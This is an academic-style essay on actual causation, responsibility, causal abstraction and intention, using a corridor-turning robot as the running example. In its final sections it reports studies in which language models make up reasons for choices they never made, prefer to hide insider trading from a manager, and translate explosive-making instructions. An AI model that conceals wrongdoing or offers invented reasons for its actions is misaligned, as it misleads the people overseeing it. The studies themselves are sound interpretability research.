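All these definitions give yes-or-no verdicts. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, which measures how close an event came to being decisive:

- degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change from their actual values before the outcome depended on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote for the winner is decisive, so each vote has degree 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each vote for the winner has degree 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure has been shown to match qualitatively how people allocate responsibility.

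The measure was built on the original Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets the investigator change other variables as well as hold them fixed. In the parallel wiring, the engineer has to change H to 0 before the turn depends on the prediction, so k is 1 and the prediction has degree 1/2. The habit also has degree 1/2, for the same reason.

In the priority wiring, holding K at 0 is enough to make the turn depend on the prediction. K was already 0, so this requires no change and k is 0. But no ordinary scene combines K = 0 with the habit and no prediction, and Chockler and Halpern let the investigator exclude such situations as unreasonable. If the engineer excludes this one, she has to change H instead, and k becomes 1.

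| Wiring | Prediction | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Priority, with K held at 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Priority, excluding situations the robot cannot produce | 1/2 | 0 |

A degree of 1 therefore doesn't always mean the outcome would have been different without the cause. This matters for measuring fault tolerance, one of the uses Chockler and Halpern suggest. If any of three states would satisfy a requirement, each has degree 1/3, and the system can lose two of them and still work. In the priority wiring, holding K at 0 gives the prediction degree 1, so the robot would appear to have no backup for it. An engineer studying fault tolerance should use the last row of the table.

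Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

An investigator can take a similar average after the event. If the two wirings seem equally likely and holding K fixed is acceptable, the prediction's expected responsibility is the average of 1/2 and 1, or 3/4, and the habit's is 1/4. These figures partly reflect the investigator's uncertainty, since neither wiring gives the prediction a degree of responsibility of 3/4. Inspecting K would replace the average with a definite answer.

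### Averaging over witnesses

Halpern-Pearl causation requires only one witness, however unusual. Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another version, the match falls two hundred feet away and sets a passing squirrel's tail alight, and the squirrel runs to the petrol station and starts the fire there. Dropping the match is a cause in both versions, but the second fire depended on a fluke. In September 2026, they proposed probabilistic causal impact (PCI), which averages over many witnesses instead of searching for one.

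To score a suspected cause, the analyst needs a causal model that can simulate interventions. Each trial has four steps:

1. Draw values for the model's random factors.
2. Draw a set of suspects that includes the one under test, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model twice with the same random factors. In the first run, give the suspects their actual values, and in the second, give them alternative values.
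4. Compare the outcomes. With a yes-or-no outcome, the trial counts if the first run reproduces what happened and the second doesn't.

The score is the share of trials that count, multiplied by the probability of drawing a set that includes the suspect. The first run tests sufficiency and the second tests necessity. Analysts choose how to draw the sets and the alternative values. For outcomes that vary by degree, they can instead score the distance between the two runs.

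The main example is a less rigid version of the bank that rejected Alice. The bank now checks the credit of 20 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. A man who fails the check still gets a loan 5 per cent of the time, and a woman who passes is refused 10 per cent of the time. Alice and Bob both have bad credit, and the bank rejects both. The table compares PCI with PNS and with SHAP, the popular method for scoring a model's inputs:

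| Suspected cause | PNS | SHAP | PCI, nothing held fixed | PCI with witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's gender | 0.045 | 0.107 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Alice's credit | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.240 | 0.199 |
| Bob's gender | 0 | −0.107 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Bob's credit | 0.860 | 0.343 | 0.228 | 0.119 |

Alice's gender ranks above her credit only in the last column. PNS gives her gender a low score because a man with her credit would probably have failed the check. PCI avoids this problem in the trials that hold fixed whether she failed a check. SHAP measures how far each feature moves the prediction from the average applicant's, so gender gets a score of the same size for Alice and Bob. But Alice's gender kept the bank from looking at her credit, while Bob's only led the bank to look at his.

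Still, Alice's credit gets a fairly high score. More than three quarters of that score comes from cases in which the bank had not checked her, and from trials that changed her gender along with her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues want a preempted cause to keep some responsibility, because the preemption might have failed. But the trials that changed both also assign her credit some responsibility when only the change of gender affected the outcome.

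The fork agent shows the same effect. Suppose each trial changes the prediction, the habit or both, equally often, and in the priority wiring also holds K at its recorded value half the time. For the episode, the scores are:

| Wiring | Prediction | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Parallel | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The prediction correctly ranks first in the priority wiring. The habit did nothing there but still scores 1/3, entirely because of trials that also removed the prediction. If the engineer changes only one suspect at a time, the habit's score in the priority wiring falls to 0. But both scores in the parallel wiring also fall to 0, because stopping that turn requires changing both suspects.

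Urbaniak and colleagues show how to recover yes-or-no verdicts. The analyst lists every set of suspects that can change the outcome with some witness, then discards any set that contains a smaller one on the list. They prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining sets are exactly the causes in the modified Halpern-Pearl sense. For the fork agent, the prediction remains under the priority wiring, and the pair remains under the parallel wiring. An engineer should therefore use this filter to identify the causes, and treat the scores only as a ranking.

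### How well the averaging works

To test PCI against known answers, the researchers built an artificial model with four kinds of factor: ordinary causes, overdetermining causes, a preempted cause, and an irrelevant factor. PCI passed all ten checks, which covered two situations. For example, it scored the active cause above the preempted one. To pass, a difference between scores only had to exceed sampling noise. The checks show that PCI ranks factors correctly in simple cases, but not that the sizes of its scores are meaningful.

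The paper compares the speed of PCI with that of checking every combination on larger versions of the rock-throwing problem, with a limit of an hour for each size. Checking every combination became infeasible at about 17 variables, while PCI continued to between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. The paper reports in one place that accuracy stayed above 85 per cent up to about 60 variables, and in another that it held at 85 per cent up to 89. The comparison somewhat overstates PCI's advantage, because there are better exact methods, such as the algorithm by Strobel and colleagues. The test problem also suited sampling, because adding variables to a successful witness never made it fail, so small sets were usually enough.

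PCI can also handle outcomes that vary by degree. In a simulated epidemic, it gave a lockdown about twice the responsibility of mask-wearing for the size of the peak, although the but-for test couldn't tell them apart. The lockdown scored higher in 18 of 20 simulated situations. PCI also ran on a commercial model that estimates property values. This shows only that the method can run at that scale, because nobody knows the right answers for that model.

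Its main weakness is that random sampling can miss a rare witness. Suppose the robot had ten backups behind its prediction, each able to make the robot turn right, and each trial held each backup fixed with probability one half. On average, only one trial in 1,024 would hold all ten fixed. An engineer who removed only the prediction in 1,000 such trials would have more than a one-in-three chance of never seeing the robot change course, and might conclude that the prediction played no part. A directed search that holds each backup fixed as it appears would find the witness much sooner.

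PCI also needs a complete causal model, including the probabilities of its random factors. For a neural network, the weights supply the equations, but the engineer must still choose which groups of neurons to treat as suspects and which to hold fixed. The scores depend on these choices and on how often each suspect is drawn. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend checking whether the ranking changes when trials can alter more suspects at once. In the parallel wiring, allowing this would raise the scores of the prediction and the habit from 0 to 1/3, but the ranking wouldn't change because the two would still be tied.

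### Choosing the claim for the purpose

To prevent a repeat, the engineer needs to know what was necessary. If the robot should behave differently in the same scene, the relevant figure is the probability of necessity for this episode. For the prediction, that is 0, and under either wiring the engineer has to deal with both the prediction and the habit. To reduce unwanted right turns across a whole fleet, the population figure is more useful. Of 100 right turns that followed a false prediction, correcting the prediction would prevent about 90. The other ten or so would be cases like this one.

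Sufficiency matters more than necessity for **predicting the next case**. The fork agent turns right whenever it predicts a blocked left corridor, so anyone who can read the prediction in advance knows what the robot will do. This would remain true in a building where the habit favoured right in half of all scenes, but the probability of necessity (PN) would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A PN measured in one building may therefore not apply in another, even if the robot hasn't changed. Sufficiency doesn't cover scenes without the prediction, where the robot still turns right whenever the habit favours it.

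**Assigning responsibility** starts with the actual causes in the episode, because population figures cannot show which routes were active and which were idle. If the robot had the priority wiring, the team that built the world model should answer for the prediction, even though the habit would have produced the same turn. If it had the parallel wiring, whoever trained the habit shares the responsibility. Degrees of responsibility can help divide it, but Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the other actions they could have taken. A court or an employer would need to consider both before holding anyone to account.

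## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

The engineer found a witness in the fork agent by using a model with the five variables P, H, S, K and A. A different choice of variables could have changed the answer. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) stress in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that an event may be an actual cause in one model of an episode but not in another.

Causal abstraction offers a principled way to choose the model. The engineer can look for causes of the robot's decision in an account that has passed tests against the network, rather than inventing one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats constructive abstraction as the condition for a system to implement a computation. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. In the paper's example, a network with thirteen variables,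 one row of four has no high-level counterpart. Such omissions are normal, since no readable account could include every activation in a large network. But the verdict may depend on an omitted variable.

### A correct summary that loses the backup

Suppose the robot has the priority wiring, and the engineer's account leaves out S and K:

- A = P or H

This short model correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on P and H. It even meets the strict form of the matching requirement in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, under which the two models must agree in every context, not just on average.

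Yet the two models give different verdicts on the episode. In the detailed model, the prediction alone caused the turn, and the witness holds K at 0. The short model has no K to hold fixed, so it gives the same verdict as the parallel wiring, which has the same equation. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, that verdict is that the prediction and the habit caused the turn as a pair, although the habit contributed nothing.

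The short model contains nothing false, but the engineer can't use it to ask the question that decides the case, which is whether the robot would have turned right without the prediction if the habit's signal had stayed silent. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) illustrates this kind of loss with a study of diet. If a high-level model replaces grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories, it can no longer express a question about 5 grams of carbohydrate.

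For this reason, they check agreement between two models one question at a time. In another of their examples, 85 per cent of the patients who took both doses of a cancer drug recovered. If everyone had to take both doses, only 50 per cent would recover, because the drug helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. A high-level model that omits wealth gives the correct 85 per cent for the patients who chose the drug, but wrongly gives the same figure for compulsory treatment. The short fork model does better, since it gives the correct answer to every question about P, H and A, including counterfactual ones, but preemption depends on K.

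### Whether a stricter abstraction would help

Beckers and Halpern's definition of constructive abstraction includes a group for low-level variables that the high-level model drops, but read literally, it doesn't let the engineer drop S and K. Setting S to 0 leaves every combination of P, H and A possible, so it counts as no intervention on the short model. Yet setting S to 0 stops the turn in a scene with the prediction and no habit. The version in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* covers only interventions on variables that the high-level model keeps, and the short model satisfies it.

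The literal reading forbids even harmless omissions, though it may look safer. If the prediction reached the action through a chain of ten relays, an account that left out any one of them would fail.

Nor does the literal reading protect preemption. Suppose the engineer keeps S and K but combines them into one variable D, the number of signals currently favouring a right turn, which can be 0, 1 or 2:

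- D = 1 if P or H is 1, and 0 otherwise
- A = 1 if D is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Setting S alone narrows D to two of its three values. No high-level intervention corresponds to this, so the definition doesn't require the two models to agree in that case. Setting S and K together fixes D, and the models then agree about the action. The high-level model is therefore a constructive abstraction even on the literal reading. But D is 1 whichever route sent the signal, so the cause of the turn is again the pair.

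Beckers and Halpern ended their paper with topics for future work, including whether an event in a low-level model could be an actual cause of an event in a high-level one. No one seems to have published a proof since then of when actual-cause verdicts stay the same under abstraction. The model with D shows that constructive abstraction doesn't guarantee that they will. Even the effects of interventions may need separate checking. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a τ-abstraction turns an interventionally valid model, roughly one that is right about interventions, into an invalid one.

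A limited guarantee follows from the modified definition. Suppose a single event is a cause in the short model, so it has a witness there. If the detailed model matches the short one on the witness's intervention, the corresponding low-level change also prevents the outcome. The event's low-level counterpart, or some part of it, is therefore a cause in the detailed model.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the prediction is not a cause by itself in the short fork model but is one in the detailed model. If an engineer finds a witness in a short account and confirms it on the network, adding detail will not remove it. But the findings that the prediction was not a cause by itself, or that the habit was part of the cause, remain provisional. Under the updated definition, adding detail can remove even a single cause, as it does with the habit, which is a cause in the short model but not in the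 detailed one.

### Which omitted variables matter

Halpern and Hitchcock apply the updated definition to the story of Suzy and Billy. In a model with only the two throws and the bottle, both throws are causes. Adding a variable for each rock's hitting the bottle leaves only Suzy's throw as a cause. They conclude that, to show that one event preempted another, a model must contain a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause. Lawyers look for the same kind of evidence. To prove that one gunman fired the fatal shot, they might show that the bullet entered from the left, when the other gunman's would have entered from the right.

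In the fork agent, K is the variable that matters. The table gives the verdict under the modified definition for each choice of variables:

| Variables besides P, H and A | Equation for the action | Cause of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | A = P or H | the pair |
| S | A = S or H | the pair |
| K | A = P or K | the prediction |
| S and K | A = S or K | the prediction |
| D, the number of signals | A = 1 if D is at least 1 | the pair |

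S doesn't help because the planner's signal would be 1 whether or not the habit also contributed. K does help, since it is 0 only because the habit's signal did not get through. Adding detail is therefore not enough, because the engineer may add a variable about the wrong route.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggested that new variables leave verdicts unchanged unless they change the pattern of paths through the model. Adding the two hits to the rock-throwing story creates a new path, because Suzy's hit also prevents Billy's. In the forest fire story, adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the main fire only lengthens an existing path, and the verdict stays the same. Halpern and Hitchcock offered this rule as an intuition and noted that nobody had yet worked out the exact conditions. The rule fits every row of the table. S only lengthens the path from the prediction to the action, whereas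 K adds another path from the prediction, through the silencing of the habit.

When an engineer applies this rule to a real network, the best candidates are places where one route could suppress another before either reaches the action. In the recording, a suppressed signal is absent even though its source is active, just as K was 0 while H was 1. The engineer then adds the candidate to the short model, uses swaps to check its equation, and searches for a witness again. If holding the candidate at its recorded value changes whether the action depends on the prediction, the candidate belongs in the model.

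Halpern and Hitchcock imagine an endless series of models, each with one more variable than the last. If the verdict stopped changing after some point, that would be a strong reason to accept the model where it settled, but if it kept switching, a lawyer could fairly object to anyone who relied on a particular model. Nobody can examine an endless series, so an engineer can only report which variables were added and whether any of them changed the verdict.

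### What makes a model a good one

Halpern and Hitchcock regard judgements of actual causation as partly subjective, because nature doesn't supply a uniquely correct set of variables. Once someone has chosen the variables, the equations are objective, since the world determines what happens under each intervention and anyone can in principle check. After a car accident, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. All three could accept the same equations and still choose to model different parts of what happened.

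This doesn't make every model acceptable. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused the crash has to justify the model behind that claim, and the other side needs to know which objections are fair. Halpern and Hitchcock base such objections on the ways a poor choice of variables can mislead people about interventions.

One fault is to give a variable too few values. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers obey the higher rank when orders conflict. If each officer's variable can only be "march" or "no order", the orders can't conflict, so the model can't represent the major's authority. Each variable needs a third value for some other order.

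Another fault is to treat values as exclusive when they aren't. Suppose a single variable records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's or Billy's. The bottle breaks on either value, and the model can't represent the case needed to show that Suzy's throw was a cause, in which neither rock hits. A robot's log could have the same defect. If its single field for the active route allows only "planner" or "habit", an engineer can't use it to represent the run needed to show that the prediction was a cause, in which neither route is active.

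Separate variables must also be logically independent. Martha can't say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so a model with a variable for each would allow a meaningless intervention. Similarly, a model of the robot should not have separate variables for "predicted an obstruction" and "predicted a wall".

Events at different times need separate variables. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and who will start a fire if he goes. With a single variable for "forest fire", the equations contradict each other, because he goes only if there is no fire, and there is a fire if he goes. Using separate variables for fires in May and June removes the contradiction. For the same reason, an engineer should use separate variables for the robot's predictions before and after the turn.

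These criteria can change a verdict. The railway switch counted as a cause of the train's arrival in a model with a variable for travel on each track. Halpern and Hitchcock object that these variables aren't independent, because a train can't be on both tracks at once. They recommend variables for whether each track is blocked. With those variables, the switch is no longer a cause under the modified definition, because the other track was clear and the train would have arrived anyway. It remains a cause under the updated definition, which lets the investigator suppose that the other track was blocked. Halpern and Hitchcock add that normality could still rule it out.

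The switch also shows that the guarantee about single causes is limited, because a witness that relies on badly chosen variables remains valid when detail is added, just as a good one does.

Bringing in normality gives the modeller even more freedom. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that someone could defeat any causal claim by ranking every possible witness as less normal than what actually happened. They look to psychology and law for limits on such rankings. In one experiment, a department allowed administrative assistants to take pens but prohibited professors from doing so. When both took one, people were more likely to attribute the resulting problem to the professor. In law, a seat belt that met the required standard but broke under extreme force would not normally count as the cause of a death. For a robot, a written specification of how its parts should work could serve as such a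 standard, provided the engineer adopts it before seeing which verdict it supports.

### Verdicts that do not depend on one model

Many philosophers want a theory in which whether one event caused another doesn't depend on the model used. McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* describes the usual approach, which counts an event as a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model, meaning a model that represents the situation appropriately. Ned Hall instead requires the event to be a cause in every apt model.

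Suppose both the short and the detailed models of the priority wiring are apt:

| Rule | Causes under the updated definition | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one apt model | the prediction and the habit, separately | the prediction, and also the pair |
| In every apt model | the prediction | none |

Only one of the four combinations gives the expected answer. To get that answer from the other three, we would have to say that the short model isn't apt, and the natural reason is that it omits K. So even with these rules, the engineer still has to find K.

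Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, requires the theory's verdict on whether one event caused another to stay the same when an inessential variable is removed from the model. Gallow suggests that a cause transmits deviant behaviour to its effect. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* begins with production, a relation between events that a suitable process links. Production fits the clearest cases of causation, but whether it holds can depend on the model. The paper therefore treats production as sufficient but not necessary for causation, and weakens it just enough to make the verdicts stable. It also labels each value of a variable in its models as default or deviant.

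Such a theory's verdict on the fork agent depends on whether it treats K as essential. If K is inessential, the verdict must be the same with and without it. But P and H play identical roles in the short model, so the theory could favour the prediction only if P and H had different default and deviant labels. If K is essential, the theory can count the prediction alone as the cause, but an engineer who overlooks K could still reach a different verdict. Model-invariance is valuable because it prevents trivial omissions from changing a verdict, but omitting K isn't trivial.

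McDonald instead argues that actual causation is relative to a set of background possibilities. Suppose one switch controls two lamps, and the wiring allows only one to be on at a time. If we hold the wiring fixed, "the first lamp is on" and "the second lamp is on" should be values of a single variable. If we allow for an extra piece of wire, both lamps could be on at once, so they need separate variables. The signals S and K are like the lamps. They are never both 1 in normal operation, but an engineer who can overwrite activations can set both to 1.

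McDonald holds that the causal facts are real and determinate once someone specifies the possibilities, but that no specification is uniquely correct. Halpern and Hitchcock would call the choice of possibilities subjective, whereas McDonald would call it a choice of which real causal structure to attend to. On either view, someone investigating a collision should report the choice along with the verdict.

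### When one label covers several states

An account can also lose information by giving the same label to states that the network treats differently. Suppose an engineer says that a robot turned right because it "predicted danger". In this example there is no habit, and the robot's action depends on what it predicts about the left corridor:

| Prediction about the left corridor | Engineer's label | Action |
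|---|---|---|
| It is blocked | danger | turns right |
| A person is approaching | danger | stops |
| The floor is wet | danger | goes left slowly |
| It is clear | no danger | goes left |

The robot predicted a blocked corridor and turned right. If the engineer replaces this prediction with "clear", the robot goes left, so "it predicted danger" passes the but-for test. But the robot also goes left if the engineer replaces the prediction with "the floor is wet", which is still labeled "danger". The robot turned right because it predicted an obstruction, and the other two of the three dangers would not have produced a right turn.

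*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) states the condition for merging values safely. A low-level model might distinguish between 300, 400, 500 and 600 milligrams of aspirin, while a high-level model records only whether someone took aspirin. Merging the four doses is safe if, for each person, they all have the same outcome. The paper also shows how merging can fail when the outcomes differ. Suppose X and Y are both 1, and setting X to 2 would make Y equal 0. If we merge the values 1 and 2 of X, setting X to the value it already has appears to change Y, which no ordinary structural causal model allows. The value "danger" has the same problem, because setting the variable to "danger" when it is already "danger" can stop the turn.

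Xia and Bareinboim describe the same condition as an assumption that the difference between the merged values has no effect on anything downstream. Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein each contain 20 calories. A model that records only calories is safe for studying body weight if the source of the calories doesn't affect weight.

The right label depends on what the engineer wants to explain. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a stuck door that opens only if its owner pushes hard. To explain why it opened, a model only needs to record whether the owner pushed hard. But if any push sets off a burglar alarm, a model that also covers the alarm has to distinguish between no push, a normal push and a hard push. Similarly, if the robot flashes a warning light at every danger, "it predicted danger" explains the light well but the turn poorly.

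Merging states can also make the counterfactual ambiguous. Suppose "no danger" covers both a wide, clear corridor and a narrow, clear one, and the robot avoids narrow corridors. Whether it would have turned right without the prediction then depends on which of these states replaces it. The Halpern-Pearl definitions require only one alternative value that makes a difference, so the prediction still counts as a cause. But an engineer who copied activations from a scene with a narrow corridor would see the robot turn right anyway and might conclude that the prediction was irrelevant.

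Swaps within a label can detect both problems. The engineer copies activations into the episode from several other scenes that have the same label as the original prediction, and the robot should still turn right each time. The engineer then repeats this with several scenes that have the opposite label, which should all produce the same result. If the results within a label differ, the engineer should split it until the results within each new label agree. Further splits are unnecessary. For example, if the robot turns right for every blocked corridor, whatever the distance to the obstruction, the distance doesn't belong in the explanation.

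A broad label may be accurate in a restricted setting. McDonald describes a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. Every red chip in the yard is scarlet, so a model in which the pigeon pecks because a chip is red is accurate there. If chips could be any colour, the same model would wrongly predict pecks at crimson ones. Similarly, "the robot turned right because it predicted danger" is accurate in a building where blocked corridors are the only danger. An engineer who gives this explanation should state which dangers the robot could have met, because someone may apply it to a building with wet floors.

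## Cause of the act or reason for the act

An engineer who has found a witness can say that the robot's prediction was an actual cause of its right turn. It doesn't follow that the robot turned right in order to avoid the left corridor, because a prediction can cause an act without being the reason for it.

### Causes that are not reasons

In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson defended the view that a person's reason for an act is a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains this view with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. Larry would also like a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, so either desire would make sense of the trip. On Davidson's view, the desire for a haircut was Larry's reason because it, together with his belief that Gus could cut his hair, caused him to go.

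Davidson later gave an example in which a belief and a desire cause an act without being the agent's reason for it. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire would have justified letting go, and they caused it, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

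Under the definitions of actual causation, the climber's thought is a cause of his letting go, which is correct because he would have held on without it. But the definitions include no condition on how a thought's content relates to what it causes.

The same thing can happen in a network through the scaling of its activations, because a large activation in one place weakens the signals everywhere else. Suppose a robot prefers the left corridor because it is shorter, and three activations matter:

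- g = 1, the drive to go left
- a = 2 if the robot predicts that the left corridor is blocked, and 0 otherwise
- b = 2 if it predicts that the right corridor is blocked, and 0 otherwise
- scaled drive = g / √(g² + a² + b²)

The robot goes left if the scaled drive is at least 0.5 and right otherwise. With no prediction, the scaled drive is 1 and the robot goes left. When the robot predicts that the left corridor is blocked, the scaled drive falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the robot goes right. The prediction therefore passes even the but-for test. But the network responds only to the prediction's size, not to what the prediction is about. A prediction that the right corridor was blocked would have had the same size and would also have sent the robot right, into the obstruction.

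Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude deviant chains. Some require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, and others require it to keep guiding the movement. A third group requires the movement to be sensitive to relevant changes. A climber who let go deliberately would release his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and wouldn't let go at all if he noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. A climber whose nerve failed would make no such adjustments. Sensitivity is the most useful condition for an engineer, who can change what a network represents and see how the action changes.

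### Predictions that never come true

When the robot turns away from a predicted collision, the cause is its representation of the collision at the moment of decision, which is what P stands for in the fork agent. A predicted event can't cause the act because it lies in the future, and if the robot turns away in time, the collision never happens.

A false prediction can therefore explain an act as well as a true one. Suppose the left corridor was clear and the robot had misread a shadow. It is still true that the robot turned right because it predicted that the left corridor was blocked, but false that it turned right because the left corridor was blocked. The second claim is true only if a real obstruction caused the prediction, for example through the camera. An accident report that gives the second claim in place of the first will hide a fault in the robot's perception.

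The representation also has to exist before the act, and an agent's later account of its reasons doesn't establish that it did. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice the others lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked what the choice had been, the answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt itself had fixed a secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. The models also produced explanations to fit whichever option had come up. A robot that can talk might likewise explain its turn with a sensible reason that played no part in causing it.

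### What an outcome has to do to count as intended

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines which outcomes an agent acted to bring about. In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

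The full definition compares policies, which are rules that link what an agent observes to what it does. It has three conditions:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each paired with the contexts in which it is to be guaranteed. The context of the episode is among them.
2. Some alternative policy would do at least as well as the actual one if those outcomes, in those contexts, were fixed at the values they have under the actual policy.
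3. No smaller set of outcomes or contexts meets the second condition.

To apply this to the robot, leave the habit aside and suppose that the left corridor is blocked in half of all scenes. Arriving at the loading bay is worth 1, and the longer right corridor costs 0.2. The robot goes right when it predicts a blocked left corridor and left otherwise. By its own model, the policies have these values:

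| Policy | Left blocked | Left clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always go left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always go left, with arrival guaranteed when the left is blocked | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If arrival were guaranteed, the alternative's value would rise from 0.5 to 1, making it better than the actual policy. The robot therefore turned right in order to arrive. Suppose that turning right also switches on the corridor lights. Guaranteeing that the lights come on would leave the alternative's value at 0.5, so the lights are a side effect.

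These values come from the agent's own model, so they depend on its prediction. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he does not intend this death. For the same reason, a robot with a false prediction can turn right in order to get past an obstruction that doesn't exist.

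Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. If the outcome in some context would have been the same under the alternative policy, guaranteeing it there would change nothing, and the third condition would remove that context from the set. So in every remaining context, a different decision would have led to a different outcome. The proof holds no other variables fixed, so it shows that the decision is a but-for cause, which is a stronger result than the theorem states.

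This corrects a fault in an earlier definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent could intend outcomes that it had no influence over. In one example, a video recommender aims to maximise watch time, and its user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends the watch time it gains while the user sleeps.

But the correction creates a problem when the outcome would happen anyway. Suppose an assassin knows that a colleague will fire if he doesn't. The victim dies either way, so under Ward and colleagues' definition the assassin can't intend the death. A defender of the definition could reply that the assassin must then have some other reason for firing, such as wanting to be the one who does it. That may be true of some assassins, but it is a strained description of one who is simply carrying out the plan.

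The theorem also concerns a different causal link from the one the engineer has been testing. The theorem's link runs from the decision to its outcome, inside the agent's model of the world. The engineer's claim, "The robot turned right because it predicted a blocked corridor," is about a link from a representation to the decision, inside the network, so evidence for one link is not evidence for the other.

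### Inferring intention from behaviour

Because it is hard to examine an agent's model, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was intended, provided again that no smaller set would have produced the change. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that chooses optimally under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

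They first applied the behavioural definition of intent to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the usual levels the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on those levels, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, and by that definition it intended to get the coin.

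Ward and colleagues also tested their definition of intention on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, GPT-4 was given the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

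The behavioural definition may give the wrong verdict in one of Ward and colleagues' examples. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Guaranteeing that the user knew how to make C-4 changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the definition it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis and the verdict is wrong. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the verdict might be right. On either reading, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The same doubt applies to the ambulance example, because news of an ambulance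 may also make advice about aspirin seem safer.

Later experiments change one fact at a time and measure rates over many runs. Shkolnikov put Gemma and Qwen in the role of a stock trader who had used inside information, and measured how strongly they preferred to conceal this from a manager. If the manager already knows, concealment can't mislead her. With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when she didn't know. This is good evidence that the chance of misleading her was part of what produced the answer. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. In Gemma it was 59 points for positively phrased questions and 8 for negatively phrased ones, and in Qwen it was 25 and 1.

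### Replacing the prediction with a different one

Removing a prediction can show that it made a difference, but not that its content did. For that, the engineer has to replace it with a prediction that recommends something else and check that the action changes accordingly. Here is how the robot with the scaling fault compares with one that responds to the content:

| Prediction written into the network | Robot that responds to the content | Robot with the scaling fault |
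|---|---|---|
| None | goes left | goes left |
| Left corridor blocked | goes right | goes right |
| Right corridor blocked | goes left | goes right |
| Both corridors blocked | stops | goes right |

The robots differ only in the last two rows, so an engineer who only removed the prediction could not tell them apart. The engineer should write down the expected actions before the runs, because almost any change looks sensible afterwards. In the fork episode, the engineer must also block the habit's signal to the action, or the habit could produce a right turn regardless of the new prediction.

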